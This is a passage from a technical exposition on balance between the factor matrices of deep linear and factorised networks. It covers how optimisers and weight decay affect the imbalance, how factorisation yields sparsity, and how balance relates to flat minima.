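The imbalance stays constant if p_1 = p_2, even if their common value changes over time. If p_1 and p_2 differ, the imbalance generally drifts, but p_1 W_2^T W_2 − p_2 W_1 W_1^T stays constant as long as p_1 and p_2 don't change over time. Kunin and colleagues use this quantity for layers with different step sizes.

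Adam goes further and gives each weight its own multiplier, based on the recent size of its gradient. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, bounds the resulting drift. Write each multiplier as a common number plus a remainder. The common part cancels, as above, so the Frobenius norm of dD_1/dt is at most

2(e_1 ‖G_1‖_F ‖W_1‖_F + e_2 ‖G_2‖_F ‖W_2‖_F),

where e_j is the size of the largest remainder in layer j.

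Sign descent moves every weight at the same speed and closely matches Adam's first step. With two scalar factors that start positive and must grow, it keeps w_2 − w_1 constant rather than D = w_2² − w_1². From (0.1, 5) with a target product of 4, the factors end at about (0.71, 5.61), and D rises from 24.99 to 30.99. Gradient flow from the same start ends at about (0.79, 5.06) with D unchanged.

Two other optimisers treat each gradient as a matrix. Muon keeps the singular vectors of the gradient, averaged over recent steps, but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. Shampoo multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, compare the resulting dynamics for factors that are balanced and share the target's singular vectors, a special case in which these optimisers do preserve balance. Under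 an idealised Muon, the singular values of every layer move at unit speed, so a singular value σ of W obeys

dσ/dt = L σ^{1−1/L} sign(μ − σ).

Muon moves a mode from size s to its target μ in time |μ^{1/L} − s^{1/L}|, where L is the number of layers. With two layers and a starting size of 0.001, a mode with target 0.1 finishes at time 0.28 and one with target 1 at time 0.97, so the smaller mode finishes first. A mode with target zero disappears at time 0.03, whereas gradient flow takes about 500,000 units of time to shrink it from 0.001 to 0.000001. Muon therefore no longer learns the largest modes first, but it removes unneeded modes quickly. Shampoo behaves like gradient descent at first and later lets small modes catch up, but it removes unneeded modes slowly.

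Singh tested nine optimisers on matrix sensing, where the task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random measurements. Both factors were 40 × 40, with starting weights of about 0.001. Every run fitted the measurements. Scalar-Adam is Adam with one shared multiplier for all weights, while RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor rescale weights individually or use only signs. The table gives averages over three seeds, with error measured relative to the norm of the true matrix.

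| Optimiser | Recovery error | Effective rank | Final ‖D_1‖_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.000007 | 2.95 | 1.65 |
| Gradient descent | 0.13 | 4.51 | 0.06 |
| Scalar-Adam | 0.20 | 5.43 | 0.14 |
| Shampoo | 0.29 | 6.95 | 1.47 |
| Lion | 0.42 | 10.58 | 7.35 |
| Signum | 0.45 | 7.83 | 1.79 |
| RMSProp | 0.53 | 12.80 | 4.74 |
| Adafactor | 0.54 | 10.72 | 3.40 |
| Adam | 0.57 | 14.37 | 5.37 |

The starting imbalance was about 0.0004, so nearly all of the final imbalance built up during training. Muon recovered the matrix almost exactly with 27 times the imbalance of gradient descent. Muon, Shampoo and signum ended with similar imbalances but very different errors, so the final imbalance predicts recovery poorly across optimisers.

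Muon's imbalance of 1.65 is modest compared with its factors. The true matrix has a Frobenius norm of about 23, and when the factors are nearly balanced, W_1 W_1^T and W_2^T W_2 each have about the same norm as the product. The imbalance is about 4% of the sum of those two norms. Muon therefore does not need exact balance, but the experiment did not test recovery from strongly unbalanced factors.

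Singh explains the ranking partly by symmetry. Applying an orthogonal matrix to the hidden coordinates at the start leaves the product's path unchanged under the first four optimisers in the table, but not under the other five. Those five depend on a choice of coordinates that has no effect on the model. Making Adam share its multipliers within each row of a factor restores the symmetry, but lowers its error only to 0.46, about 30% of the way to scalar-Adam's error. The rest of the gap comes from the large steps that Adam takes in weak directions.

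The same dependence appears in the query and key matrices of attention heads. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that differed only by a rotation inside each head. The two models in a pair stayed together up to rounding error under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step and their query-key products ended 56% apart.

Muon's success depended on its step size and on the target. Singh chose each optimiser's step size using its error against the true matrix, which a user would not know. At a step size of 0.003, Muon fitted the measurements, but its error against the true matrix was 0.92. Gradient descent did better than Muon once more than about 4% of the target's squared norm lay outside its three largest singular directions. Symmetry does not by itself determine whether an optimiser recovers the matrix, since signum recovered it almost perfectly in a longer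 run with a step size that shrank slowly enough.

The closed equation for W requires exact balance, while the strong largest-first order that gradient flow produces from a small start requires near-balance. Training can converge and ReLU networks can learn features without either, and imbalance can speed up convergence. Low-rank recovery does not always depend on the largest-first order, since Muon can recover an exactly low-rank matrix without it.

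## Why does weight decay equalise the factors and make their zeros coincide?

Weight decay adds the penalty (λ/2)(‖W_1‖_F² + ... + ‖W_L‖_F²) to the loss, so gradient flow becomes

dW_j/dt = −G_j − λW_j.

Without the second term, W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} and W_j W_j^T both change at the rate −(A + A^T), which is why their difference stays constant. The second term adds a shrinkage proportional to each matrix's own size:

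d(W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1})/dt = −(A + A^T) − 2λ W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1},

d(W_j W_j^T)/dt = −(A + A^T) − 2λ W_j W_j^T.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives dD_j/dt = −2λD_j, so

D_j(t) = e^{−2λt} D_j(0).

Every entry of the imbalance shrinks by the same factor, at a rate that depends on neither the loss nor the data. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states this as a lemma for any two neighbouring layers that affect a differentiable loss only through their product. It credits the lemma to a 2024 paper on attention layers by Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald.

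A gradient descent step of size η covers η units of time, so the imbalance falls by a factor of e in about 1/(2ηλ) steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 10,000 steps, or about 26 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128. The table shows two scalar factors that start at w_2 = 4 and w_1 = 1. The loss ½(w_2 w_1 − 4)² keeps their product very close to 4.

| Steps | w_2² − w_1² | w_2 | w_1 |
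|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 2.76 | 1.45 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 2.27 | 1.76 |
| 50,000 | 0.10 | 2.01 | 1.99 |

The product equals its target from the start, so the 50,000 steps do little except equalise the factors.

The same argument covers every conserved quantity that is a sum of squared weights with plus or minus signs. Gradient flow on the loss alone leaves such a quantity fixed, and weight decay multiplies every square in it by e^{−2λt}. In a ReLU network, the difference between the squared lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights therefore decays, but the off-diagonal entries of D_j need not decay, because gradient flow on the loss doesn't conserve them. In an attention head without rotary encoding, every entry of Q^T Q − K^T K decays.

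In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of forgetting in practice. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 images, varying the overall scale of the starting weights. Normalisation makes a layer's squared norm a conserved quantity of gradient flow, so each layer should keep its starting norm until something breaks the conservation law. With batches of 128, a step size of 0.001 and no weight decay, test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, even though every run fitted more than 99.5% of the training examples. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely narrowed the gap.

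With a step size that started at 0.01, λ = 0.001 still left a spread of 17.4 percentage points, but λ = 0.005 reduced it to below 1 point. Das and colleagues measure progress by λ times the sum of all the step sizes, which they estimate at 0.94 in the first case and 4.7 in the second. Their estimate ignores the gradual reduction of the step size during training, and accounting for it roughly halves both numbers. The formula then predicts that 39% of a conserved sum of squares remains in the first case and 0.9% in the second. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because accuracy is an indirect measure of a conserved quantity and weight decay also affects accuracy in other ways.

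### The smallest factorisation of a given product

Weight decay favours balance because balanced factors are the smallest. Lindsey and Menon prove that, when the layers are square and the product matrix has full rank, the factorisations of that matrix with the smallest sum of squared Frobenius norms are exactly the balanced ones. Their proof uses the Kempf–Ness theorem, a result in geometric invariant theory about the shortest vectors in the orbits of a symmetry group. For two layers, an elementary argument is enough.

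Start from balanced factors W_2 and W_1. Every other factorisation of their product has the form W_2 P^{-1} and P W_1. Any invertible P is an orthogonal matrix times e^S for some symmetric S, and the orthogonal part does not affect the norms. So it suffices to follow the path P = e^{sS} as s goes from 0 to 1. In the hidden coordinates that make S diagonal, with entries S_a, the sum of squares along the path is

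Σ_a (e^{−2sS_a} × squared outgoing length of neuron a + e^{2sS_a} × squared incoming length of neuron a).

This is a sum of exponentials with non-negative coefficients, so it is convex in s. Its slope at s = 0 is −2 trace(S D_1), which is zero because the starting factors are balanced. A convex function with zero slope at the start never falls below its starting value, so no factorisation is smaller than the balanced one. Conversely, if D_1 is not zero, taking S = D_1 makes the slope −2‖D_1‖_F², so a small step along the path shrinks the factors without changing the product.

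Lindsey and Menon also study a flow that shrinks the factors while holding their product fixed. With a decay coefficient of 1, the imbalance D_j falls as e^{−2t}, the same rate as in ordinary training with λ = 1. The rates agree because the rest of weight decay, which shrinks the product, moves the weights at right angles to the directions that keep the product fixed, and such movement does not change D_j to first order.

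In *Unified Perspectives on Balancedness and Parameter-norm Evolution in Neural Nets*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) extend the result from chains of matrices to networks that alternate trainable linear operators, possibly infinite-dimensional, with fixed nonlinearities that scale with their inputs, as ReLU does. They prove that consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them approach balance exponentially fast under weight decay. They also show that the loss changes each layer's squared norm through a single number, the inner product of the network's output with the negative gradient of the loss at that output.

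Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, replace the chain with a tree. Each node holds a map that is linear in each of several inputs separately, so the network can multiply signals from different branches and compute nonlinear functions. As in the chain, balance and minimum norm coincide, weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially, and the minimum-norm factorisation is unique up to rotations of the internal connections. This uniqueness fails when the connections form a cycle. For squared error and a target that the tree can represent, they also prove that every local minimum with minimum-norm factors is global. They show that the norm condition is necessary by constructing a bad local minimum with unbalanced factors.

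For ReLU networks, the matching condition applies to individual neurons. Baldi, Alexos and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Synaptic Neural Balance*, call a neuron balanced when its incoming and outgoing weights have the same total penalty. The penalty can be any function summed over the weights, and with squared weights this is neuron-wise balance. A single neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v can be balanced in one step, by multiplying u by √(‖v‖/‖u‖) and dividing v by the same number. In a deep network, this step disturbs the balance of neurons in the adjacent layers. *Weight-Balancing Fixes and Flows for Deep Learning* (Saul, 2023) gives a procedure for finding rescaling factors for all the neurons that minimise the size of the weights without changing the function the network computes.

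### The penalty that the product feels

For scalar factors, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives the size of the smallest factorisation. The average of L non-negative numbers is at least the L-th root of their product, with equality only when they are all equal. Applied to the squares of factors with w_L...w_1 = w, this gives

(w_1² + ... + w_L²)/L ≥ (w_1² × ... × w_L²)^{1/L} = |w|^{2/L}.

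The weight-decay penalty (λ/2)(w_1² + ... + w_L²) is therefore at least (λL/2)|w|^{2/L}, and it equals this bound exactly when the factors are balanced. Minimising the loss plus weight decay over the factors gives the same w as minimising F(w) + (λL/2)|w|^{2/L} over w.

Depth changes the shape of this penalty. The table compares a small weight with a large one, leaving out the common coefficient.

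| Factors | Penalty on the product | Cost of w = 1 | Cost of w = 0.01 | Cost of 100 weights of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w² | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | \|w\| | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 | \|w\|^{1/2} | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |

With a single factor, spreading a total of 1 evenly over a hundred weights incurs a hundredth of the penalty of putting it all in one weight, so ordinary weight decay produces many small weights. With two factors, the penalties are equal. With four, spreading the total incurs ten times the penalty, so setting most weights to zero lowers it.

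The two-factor penalty is the lasso penalty, which statisticians use to select variables. Adding it to the loss ½(w − μ)² with μ > 0 puts the minimum at w = μ − λ if μ exceeds λ, and at exactly zero otherwise. With three or more factors, zero is a local minimum for every μ, because near zero the product of the factors is much smaller than the sum of their squares. Whether training escapes this minimum depends on where it starts. If L equal factors start at a small positive value a, they grow only if, to a close approximation, μa^{L−1} exceeds λa. With μ = 1 and λ = 0.01, each factor must start above 0.01 when L = 3, and above 0.1 when L = 4.

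For matrices, the singular values take the place of |w|. In a balanced factorisation, each singular value σ of W appears in every layer as σ^{1/L}, so the layers' squared norms add up to LΣσ^{2/L}. Since balanced factors are the smallest, weight decay acts at balance as the penalty

(λL/2) Σ σ^{2/L}.

For two layers this is λ times the nuclear norm. For more layers, the sum is a power of the *Schatten quasi-norm* of order 2/L, which is not a norm because it violates the triangle inequality. It penalises small singular values heavily compared with large ones, so it favours low rank just as the scalar penalty favours zeros.

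The 2 × 2 completion problem with both diagonal entries known to be 1 illustrates the effect of depth. The identity has singular values 1 and 1, and the matrix of all ones has singular values 2 and 0. Both have nuclear norm 2, so weight decay on two layers penalises them equally. With four layers, the sum of the square roots of the singular values is 2 for the identity and only 1.41 for the matrix of ones, so weight decay favours the rank-one matrix. Training may still not reach it, because factors that start at a multiple of the identity stay diagonal even with weight decay.

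In *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021) checked the two-factor bound in a ResNet20 image classifier with most layers split into two factors. They compared half the sum of the factors' squared norms with its lower bound, the nuclear norm of the products. The two values stayed close throughout training on CIFAR-10, for several ranks and both kinds of starting weights they tried. The factors were therefore nearly balanced, and weight decay was in effect penalising the nuclear norm.

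Penalising the squared Frobenius norm of the product, rather than of the factors, gave more accurate models, even though the factors already capped the rank. Weight decay on the factors adds a further low-rank penalty, which someone who factorises a layer only to save memory may do better without.

### Why the factors vanish together

While w_2² − w_1² has a fixed nonzero value D, the two factors cannot both be zero. If their product goes to zero, the smaller factor goes to zero and the larger one settles at √|D|, which is 0.17 for D = 0.03. Weight decay multiplies D by e^{−2λt}, and so multiplies √|D| by e^{−λt}.

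The sum and difference of the two factors show when this happens:

d(w_2 + w_1)/dt = −(λ + F'(w))(w_2 + w_1),

d(w_2 − w_1)/dt = −(λ − F'(w))(w_2 − w_1).

If the slope F'(w) stays smaller in magnitude than λ, both brackets are positive, so the sum and difference decay to zero, and so do both factors. The lasso sets a weight to zero under the same condition. Gradient flow reaches exact zero only in the limit.

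Weight decay acts on a neuron in the same way. The difference between the squared lengths of its outgoing and incoming weight vectors decays to zero, so when the neuron stops contributing, the weights on both sides shrink to zero and it can be deleted. Without weight decay, the weights on one side may stay nonzero, as the losing neurons' incoming weights did in Wang's ReLU networks.

In a linear network the shared zeros can lie along any direction of the hidden layer, because D_j = 0 implies that W_{j+1} z = 0 if and only if W_j^T z = 0. The later layer therefore maps a direction z to zero exactly when the earlier layer's output never has a component along z.

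Stochastic gradient descent cannot leave a state in which all the factors are zero. The gradient of each factor is F'(w) times the product of the others, so with two or more factors it contains at least one zero. It vanishes for every minibatch, whatever the data, and weight decay multiplies zero by a constant. A zero in one factor alone does not last in this way. With w_2 = 0 and w_1 = 0.17, the gradient of w_2 is 0.17 F'(w), and the next minibatch can bring the weight back. (With momentum, the weights must also have stopped moving before zero becomes permanent.)

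Scalar factors that are equal also stay equal. If w_2 = w_1, both receive the same gradient and take the same step, whatever the step size. Minibatch noise, like weight decay, moves the factors towards such states.

### Deep weight factorisation

In *Deep Weight Factorization*, Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) use this mechanism to make ordinary networks sparse. They replace every weight and bias with a product of L scalars, train the scalars with SGD and weight decay, and multiply them together at the end. They prove that the factorised problem has the same local and global minima as the original network with the penalty |w|^{2/L} on each weight, provided the penalty's coefficient is matched to the weight decay. The two-factor version comes from earlier work on regression.

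The slope of |w| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so gradient descent on a direct |w| penalty keeps stepping over zero instead of settling there. Factorising the weights avoids this problem because the squared penalty on the factors is smooth everywhere. In a small fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, splitting each weight into two factors left about one weight in 350 at 80% test accuracy. For the same accuracy, the direct penalty followed by pruning needed twice as many weights as the two-factor network and three times as many as a three-factor network.

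Kolb and colleagues compared their method with three ways of pruning. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights after training, while SNIP and SynFlow choose which weights to delete before training. The table gives the number of original weights per remaining weight in the sparsest network whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the full network's.

| Method | LeNet-300-100, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet |
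|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 141 | 466 | 484 | 60 |
| Three factors | 506 | 573 | 440 | 67 |
| Four factors | 486 | 445 | 215 | 13 |
| Magnitude pruning | 156 | 211 | 37 | 60 |
| SynFlow | 141 | 210 | 46 | 24 |
| SNIP | 76 | 140 | 28 | 18 |

Networks with three factors beat every pruning method in all four columns, though only narrowly on Tiny ImageNet, the hardest task. Networks with four factors did poorly on that task, and using more than four made training harder without increasing sparsity. A five-point loss is too large for many uses, so these results mainly concern extreme compression. At very high sparsity, magnitude pruning and SNIP deleted whole layers, whereas the factorised networks spread their zeros more evenly.

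The method fails from standard starting weights. In a layer with 300 inputs, a standard scheme gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.058. The product of four factors of that size has a standard deviation of about 0.00001, so signals fade as they pass through the layers. Making the factors larger corrects the variance, but most products of four Gaussians are still very close to zero, while a few are very far from it. The product's kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers are, is 81, compared with 3 for a single Gaussian. Weights that start too close to zero never move, so Kolb and colleagues also exclude very small and very large factors. Biases, which often start at zero in ordinary networks, must start at nonzero values here, because a bias whose factors are all zero can never change.

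Small steps cause a different failure, a lack of sparsity. In one comparison with four factors, a large step size removed 99.4% of the weights, while a small one gave the same test accuracy but no sparsity. Slow decay of the imbalance probably explains part of the difference. With λ = 0.0005, lowering η from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the time for the imbalance to shrink by a factor of e from 10,000 steps to a million. Kolb and colleagues conjecture that larger steps also strengthen the pull of gradient noise towards equal factors. But keeping the step size large can hurt generalisation. A four-factor ResNet-18 became sparse but generalised poorly until a schedule lowered the step size.

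### D-Gating: removing whole groups

Scattered zeros save little time on standard hardware, which handles full blocks of numbers most efficiently. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, remove whole groups of weights, such as a neuron, a convolutional filter or an attention head. They write the weights w_g of each group as a vector ω_g multiplied by L − 1 scalar gates. (The D in the name is their symbol for the number of factors.) At balance, every gate has the same absolute value as the length of ω_g, and the same inequality as before turns weight decay into the penalty

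(λL/2) Σ_g ‖w_g‖^{2/L}.

For L = 2 this is the group lasso, which penalises the Euclidean length of each group and so either keeps or deletes the whole group. Kolb and colleagues prove that the gated and directly penalised problems have the same local minima.

They fix the strength of the penalty on the product and call it λ, so each factor's decay coefficient in the notation used here is 2/L times their λ. In their notation the imbalance decays as e^{−4λt/L}, which is the familiar e^{−2λt} in ours. For a fixed penalty on the product, the factors therefore balance more slowly when the gating is deeper.

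Their measurements on a small fully connected network trained with SGD on MNIST digits agree with this. They tracked the gap between the weight-decay penalty and its value for balanced factors with the same product. The gap shrank exponentially, faster with a larger λ and more slowly with more factors. For two scalar factors, the formulas predict that the gap shrinks as e^{−2λt} when the product is zero, and about twice as fast when the product is nonzero, because the gap is then proportional to the square of the imbalance.

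The equivalence is useful only if training lasts long enough for the imbalance to disappear. Kolb and colleagues simulated a regression with 40 groups of five features, seven of which affected the outcome, and computed the group lasso solution with a specialised solver. When λ was above a certain value, the imbalance had vanished by the end of training and two-factor gating gave the same solution as the solver. Below that value, the factors were still unbalanced and the two solutions differed.

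In larger experiments that selected input features on six datasets, gating with two factors was often worse than two specialised methods, but gating with three or four factors beat both at almost every level of sparsity. When removing convolutional filters, all the gated networks kept more accuracy at a given sparsity than magnitude pruning and two related methods. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, gating removed attention heads smoothly as λ increased, whereas penalising the heads directly removed none without a separate pruning step.

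As with single weights, SGD cannot move a group away from zero once its vector and gates are all zero. Two equal gates also stay equal after every finite step, because both are scalars. However, a gate and the length of ω_g can become unequal, because a step can also change the vector's direction, which adds a term proportional to η² to the imbalance.

### Sparsity without weight decay

Factorised models can also find sparse solutions without a penalty if their factors start equal and very small. *More is Less* (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2023) studies the recovery of an unknown vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. The vector is written as the difference of two entrywise products, each with L factors, so that its entries can take either sign. The paper proves that if all the factors start at the same small positive value, gradient flow fits the measurements exactly and reaches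 a vector whose ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) is within a fraction ε of the smallest possible. Gradient flow therefore recovers sparse vectors from about as few random Gaussian measurements as direct ℓ1 minimisation needs.

Depth has a different effect here than under weight decay. The favoured quantity is the ℓ1 norm whatever the depth, but adding factors makes the approximation to its minimum more accurate. For 1,000 unknown entries, a smallest ℓ1 norm of 1 and products that start at 10^{−12}, the theorem's bound on ε is 38% for two factors, 0.17% for three and 0.009% for four.

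Deeper products gain this accuracy but take longer to grow from a small starting value. By the speed formula for balanced factors, an entry with a constant pull of 1 needs about 14 units of time to grow from 10^{−12} to 1 with two factors, 10,000 with three and 500,000 with four. With three or more factors, a smaller starting value reduces the error bound and increases the growth time in the same proportion.

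Weight decay removes the imbalance between the factors during training, so they don't have to start out equal or tiny, but the trained model no longer fits the data exactly. With two factors, λ = 0.01 and a target of 1, the product settles at 0.99.

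## Are balanced solutions the flattest ones?

Weight decay favours balanced factors because they are the smallest. We can also compare the factorisations of a matrix by how steeply the loss rises around each one. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights, measures this. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so moving the weights a small distance r along an eigenvector of the Hessian raises the loss by about ½r² times the eigenvalue. The *sharpness* of a minimum is the largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the direction of steepest rise. A global minimum is *flat* if no other global minimum has a lower sharpness.

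Take two scalar factors and the loss F = (m − w_2 w_1)². Where w_2 w_1 = m, the second derivatives are 2w_2² for w_1, 2w_1² for w_2 and 2w_1 w_2 for the pair. One eigenvalue of this Hessian is 0, in the direction (w_1, −w_2), because rescaling leaves the product unchanged. The other, in the direction (w_2, w_1), is the sharpness:

2(w_1² + w_2²) = 2√(D² + 4m²),

where D = w_2² − w_1². The sharpness is least, at 4|m|, when D = 0, and it grows with |D|. For two scalars, then, flat and balanced mean the same thing.

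Gradient flow keeps D constant, so the starting weights and the target determine how sharp the final minimum is. With a target of 4, the start (0.1, 0.2) led to (1.996, 2.004), where the sharpness is about 16. The start (0.1, 5) led to (0.790, 5.061), where it is about 52.5. A move of length 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by 0.08 at the balanced end point and by 0.26 at the unbalanced one. Sharpness also limits the step size η, since gradient descent cannot converge to a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η.

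*Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula to a network with one input, one output and any number of hidden neurons. If u holds the hidden neurons' incoming weights and v their outgoing weights, the sharpness is 2(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²). (The paper's value is half this because it puts ½ in front of the loss.) Since u·v = m, the sharpness is at least 4|m|, with equality only if v = u or v = −u, and in both cases D_1 = 0.

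Balancing each neuron is not enough to minimise sharpness here. With u = (2.5, 1.5) and v = (2.5, −1.5), each neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of equal size, and the product is 6.25 − 2.25 = 4. But the sharpness is 34, more than twice the minimum of 16, because the second neuron's contribution partly cancels the first's.

### The least sharpness at any depth

For a network of L layers with loss ‖M − W_L...W_1‖_F², suppose the product equals M. Changing each layer by a small matrix U_j changes the product by about

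Σ_j (W_L...W_{j+1}) U_j (W_{j−1}...W_1),

and the loss rises by the squared Frobenius norm of this sum. Let J be the linear map from the changes in the weights to the change in the product. The Hessian is then 2J^T J, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as 2JJ^T, and JJ^T sends a matrix G to

Σ_j A_j G B_j,

where A_j = (W_L...W_{j+1})(W_L...W_{j+1})^T and B_j = (W_{j−1}...W_1)^T(W_{j−1}...W_1). The sharpness is twice the largest eigenvalue of this map.

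Kamber and Parhi proved this formula for every global minimum. They write it as 2σ_max(Σ_j B_j ⊗ A_j), where σ_max is the spectral norm and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which turns the map into an ordinary matrix. Earlier formulas covered only special cases, such as balanced minima or scalar factors.

The same map turned the gradient into the velocity of the product matrix W in the equation dW/dt = −Σ_j A_j G B_j. Around a minimum, the loss is therefore steepest in the directions where gradient flow moves W fastest. For two scalars, w_1² + w_2² sets both the speed and the sharpness, so unbalanced factors converge faster, but to a minimum with higher curvature.

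Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Wide Minima in Deep Networks*, had already found the least sharpness that any factorisation of M can have:

2L σ_max(M)^(2−2/L).

This value follows from a short argument. Let σ be the largest singular value of M, with left and right singular vectors u and v. Let q_j be the length of v after passing through the first j−1 layers, and p_j the length of u after passing backwards through the transposed layers L to j+1. Applying the map to G = uv^T shows that the map's largest eigenvalue is at least Σ_j p_j² q_j².

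Between layers j and j+1, the forward vector has length q_{j+1} and the backward vector has length p_j. Their inner product is u^T M v = σ, so p_j q_{j+1} ≥ σ. Multiplying these L−1 inequalities and using q_1 = p_L = 1 shows that the product of the L numbers p_j q_j is at least σ^(L−1). The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means then gives Σ_j p_j² q_j² ≥ Lσ^(2−2/L).

Balanced factorisations reach this bound. For balanced layers, A_j and B_j are fractional powers of MM^T and M^T M, and the largest eigenvalue of the map is exactly Lσ^(2−2/L). So at every depth, all balanced factorisations of M are flat.

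A flat minimum reaches the bound only if q_j = σ^((j−1)/L) for every j, so each layer must stretch the strongest input signal by the same factor, σ^(1/L), as balanced layers do. Mulayoff and Michaeli call such networks "nearly balanced". They also show that one left singular vector of each layer is a right singular vector of the next, which creates a separate path for this signal; the other directions are less constrained.

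### Two layers: only the largest singular value counts

With two layers, the map sends G to W_2 W_2^T G + G W_1^T W_1. Its eigenvalues are all the sums of one eigenvalue of W_2 W_2^T and one of W_1^T W_1. The sharpness is twice the largest such sum:

2(σ_max(W_1)² + σ_max(W_2)²).

Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, found this formula independently of Kamber and Parhi. Since σ_max(W_1)σ_max(W_2) ≥ σ_max(M), the sharpness is at least 4σ_max(M), and a factorisation is flat exactly when

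σ_max(W_1) = σ_max(W_2) = √σ_max(M).

Balanced layers satisfy this condition, but so do many unbalanced ones. Kamber and Parhi give the factors W_2 = diag(√11, 2/3, 1) and W_1 = diag(√11, 3, 1), which have equal spectral norms but unequal Frobenius norms. Their sharpness is 2(11 + 11) = 44, the least possible for their product, diag(11, 2, 1), but their imbalance is diag(0, −8.56, 0).

Equal spectral norms do not guarantee flatness either. The unbalanced layers W_1 = diag(2, 1) and W_2 = diag(1, 2) have a sharpness of 16, while a balanced factorisation of the same product has a sharpness of 8. Both spectral norms are larger than the product requires because the two layers stretch different directions most.

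For M = diag(a, b) with a > b > 0, Josz works out every flat factorisation with two hidden neurons. Up to a rotation of the hidden layer, they are

W_2 = diag(√a, t√b) and W_1 = diag(√a, √b/t),

with t between √(b/a) and √(a/b). The direction with singular value a must be balanced. The other can be unbalanced as long as neither layer stretches it by more than √a, which allows an imbalance of up to a − b²/a in size. With a = 11 and b = 2, this limit is about 10.6.

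The freedom disappears when M is square and all its singular values are equal, as with a single input and output. It is greatest in directions that M maps to zero. For M = diag(4, 0), the factors W_2 = diag(2, 1.5) and W_1 = diag(2, 0) are flat, although W_2 has rank 2 and the product has rank 1. Unlike a balanced minimum, a flat one can therefore have nonzero weights that contribute nothing to the output.

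With two layers, flatness still limits the imbalance. Neither W_2^T W_2 nor W_1 W_1^T has an eigenvalue above σ_max(M), so no eigenvalue of D_1 exceeds σ_max(M) in absolute value.

Josz also studies the gradient flow of ¼‖D_1‖_F² from a global minimum. This flow changes the factors but not their product, and the factors converge to balanced ones. The sharpness never rises during the flow, and after time t it is at most 4σ_max(M) + 2/t. Josz also proves that, for two-layer factorisations, every minimum that is flattest among its neighbours is flattest among all global minima.

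### Three or more layers

With deeper networks, even the condition on the spectral norms fails. Kamber and Parhi give an example, which they credit to the AI model Claude Fable 5, with M = diag(1, 1/10) and

W_3 = diag(1, 1/2), W_2 = diag(1, 2/11), W_1 = diag(1, 11/10).

The four nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are 6, 4.50, 2.52 and 0.70. The largest equals the lowest possible sharpness for this M, 2 × 3 × 1 = 6, so the factorisation is flat. But the spectral norm of W_1 is 1.1, and the other two layers each have spectral norm 1. The first layer stretches the weaker signal more than the stronger one, and the later layers shrink the weaker signal enough to keep the curvature in that direction below 6.

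This example also shows that a flat minimum need not satisfy a condition that Kamber and Parhi propose for deep networks. The condition is that, for every layer, the spectral norm of the product of all later layers times that of the product of all earlier layers equals σ_max(M)^(1−1/L). Any minimum that satisfies it is flat, and the converse holds for networks with a single input and output. In the example, the values for the three layers are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the condition fails.

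A simpler case shows that the imbalance can be as large as we like. Take one input, one output and two hidden layers of two neurons, with

W_1 = (1, 0)^T, W_2 = diag(1, x), W_3 = (1, 0).

The product is 1 for every x. The weight x connects two neurons that have no other connections, so to first order it does not affect how the output responds to changes in the weights. The sharpness is therefore 6 for every x, the lowest possible value, even though D_1 = diag(0, x²) and the minimum is unbalanced whenever x ≠ 0. With two layers and a single input and output, a flat minimum had to be balanced.

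These examples show that flat minima in deep matrix factorisation need not be balanced. According to Kamber and Parhi, one of the proofs in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) assumes that they are. The paper's result that balanced minima have the least possible sharpness still holds.

### Other measures of flatness

The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, measures the average curvature over all directions instead of the largest. With two layers, d_0 inputs and d_2 outputs, adding up the eigenvalues gives

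2(d_0 ‖W_2‖_F² + d_2 ‖W_1‖_F²).

The dimensions appear in the trace because each hidden neuron has d_0 incoming weights, one per input. The second derivative for each of these weights is twice the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector, so together the incoming weights of all hidden neurons contribute 2d_0‖W_2‖_F² to the trace. Similarly, the outgoing weights contribute 2d_2‖W_1‖_F².

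To find the factors with the least trace, replace W_2 with √d_0 W_2 and W_1 with √d_2 W_1. The trace is then twice an ordinary sum of squared norms, which is smallest when the rescaled factors are balanced. In terms of the original factors, this means

d_0 W_2^T W_2 = d_2 W_1 W_1^T.

For a nonzero M, these factors are balanced only if M is square (d_0 = d_2). The table shows how much the two measures can differ for a network with 100 inputs, one output and a product matrix of norm 1.

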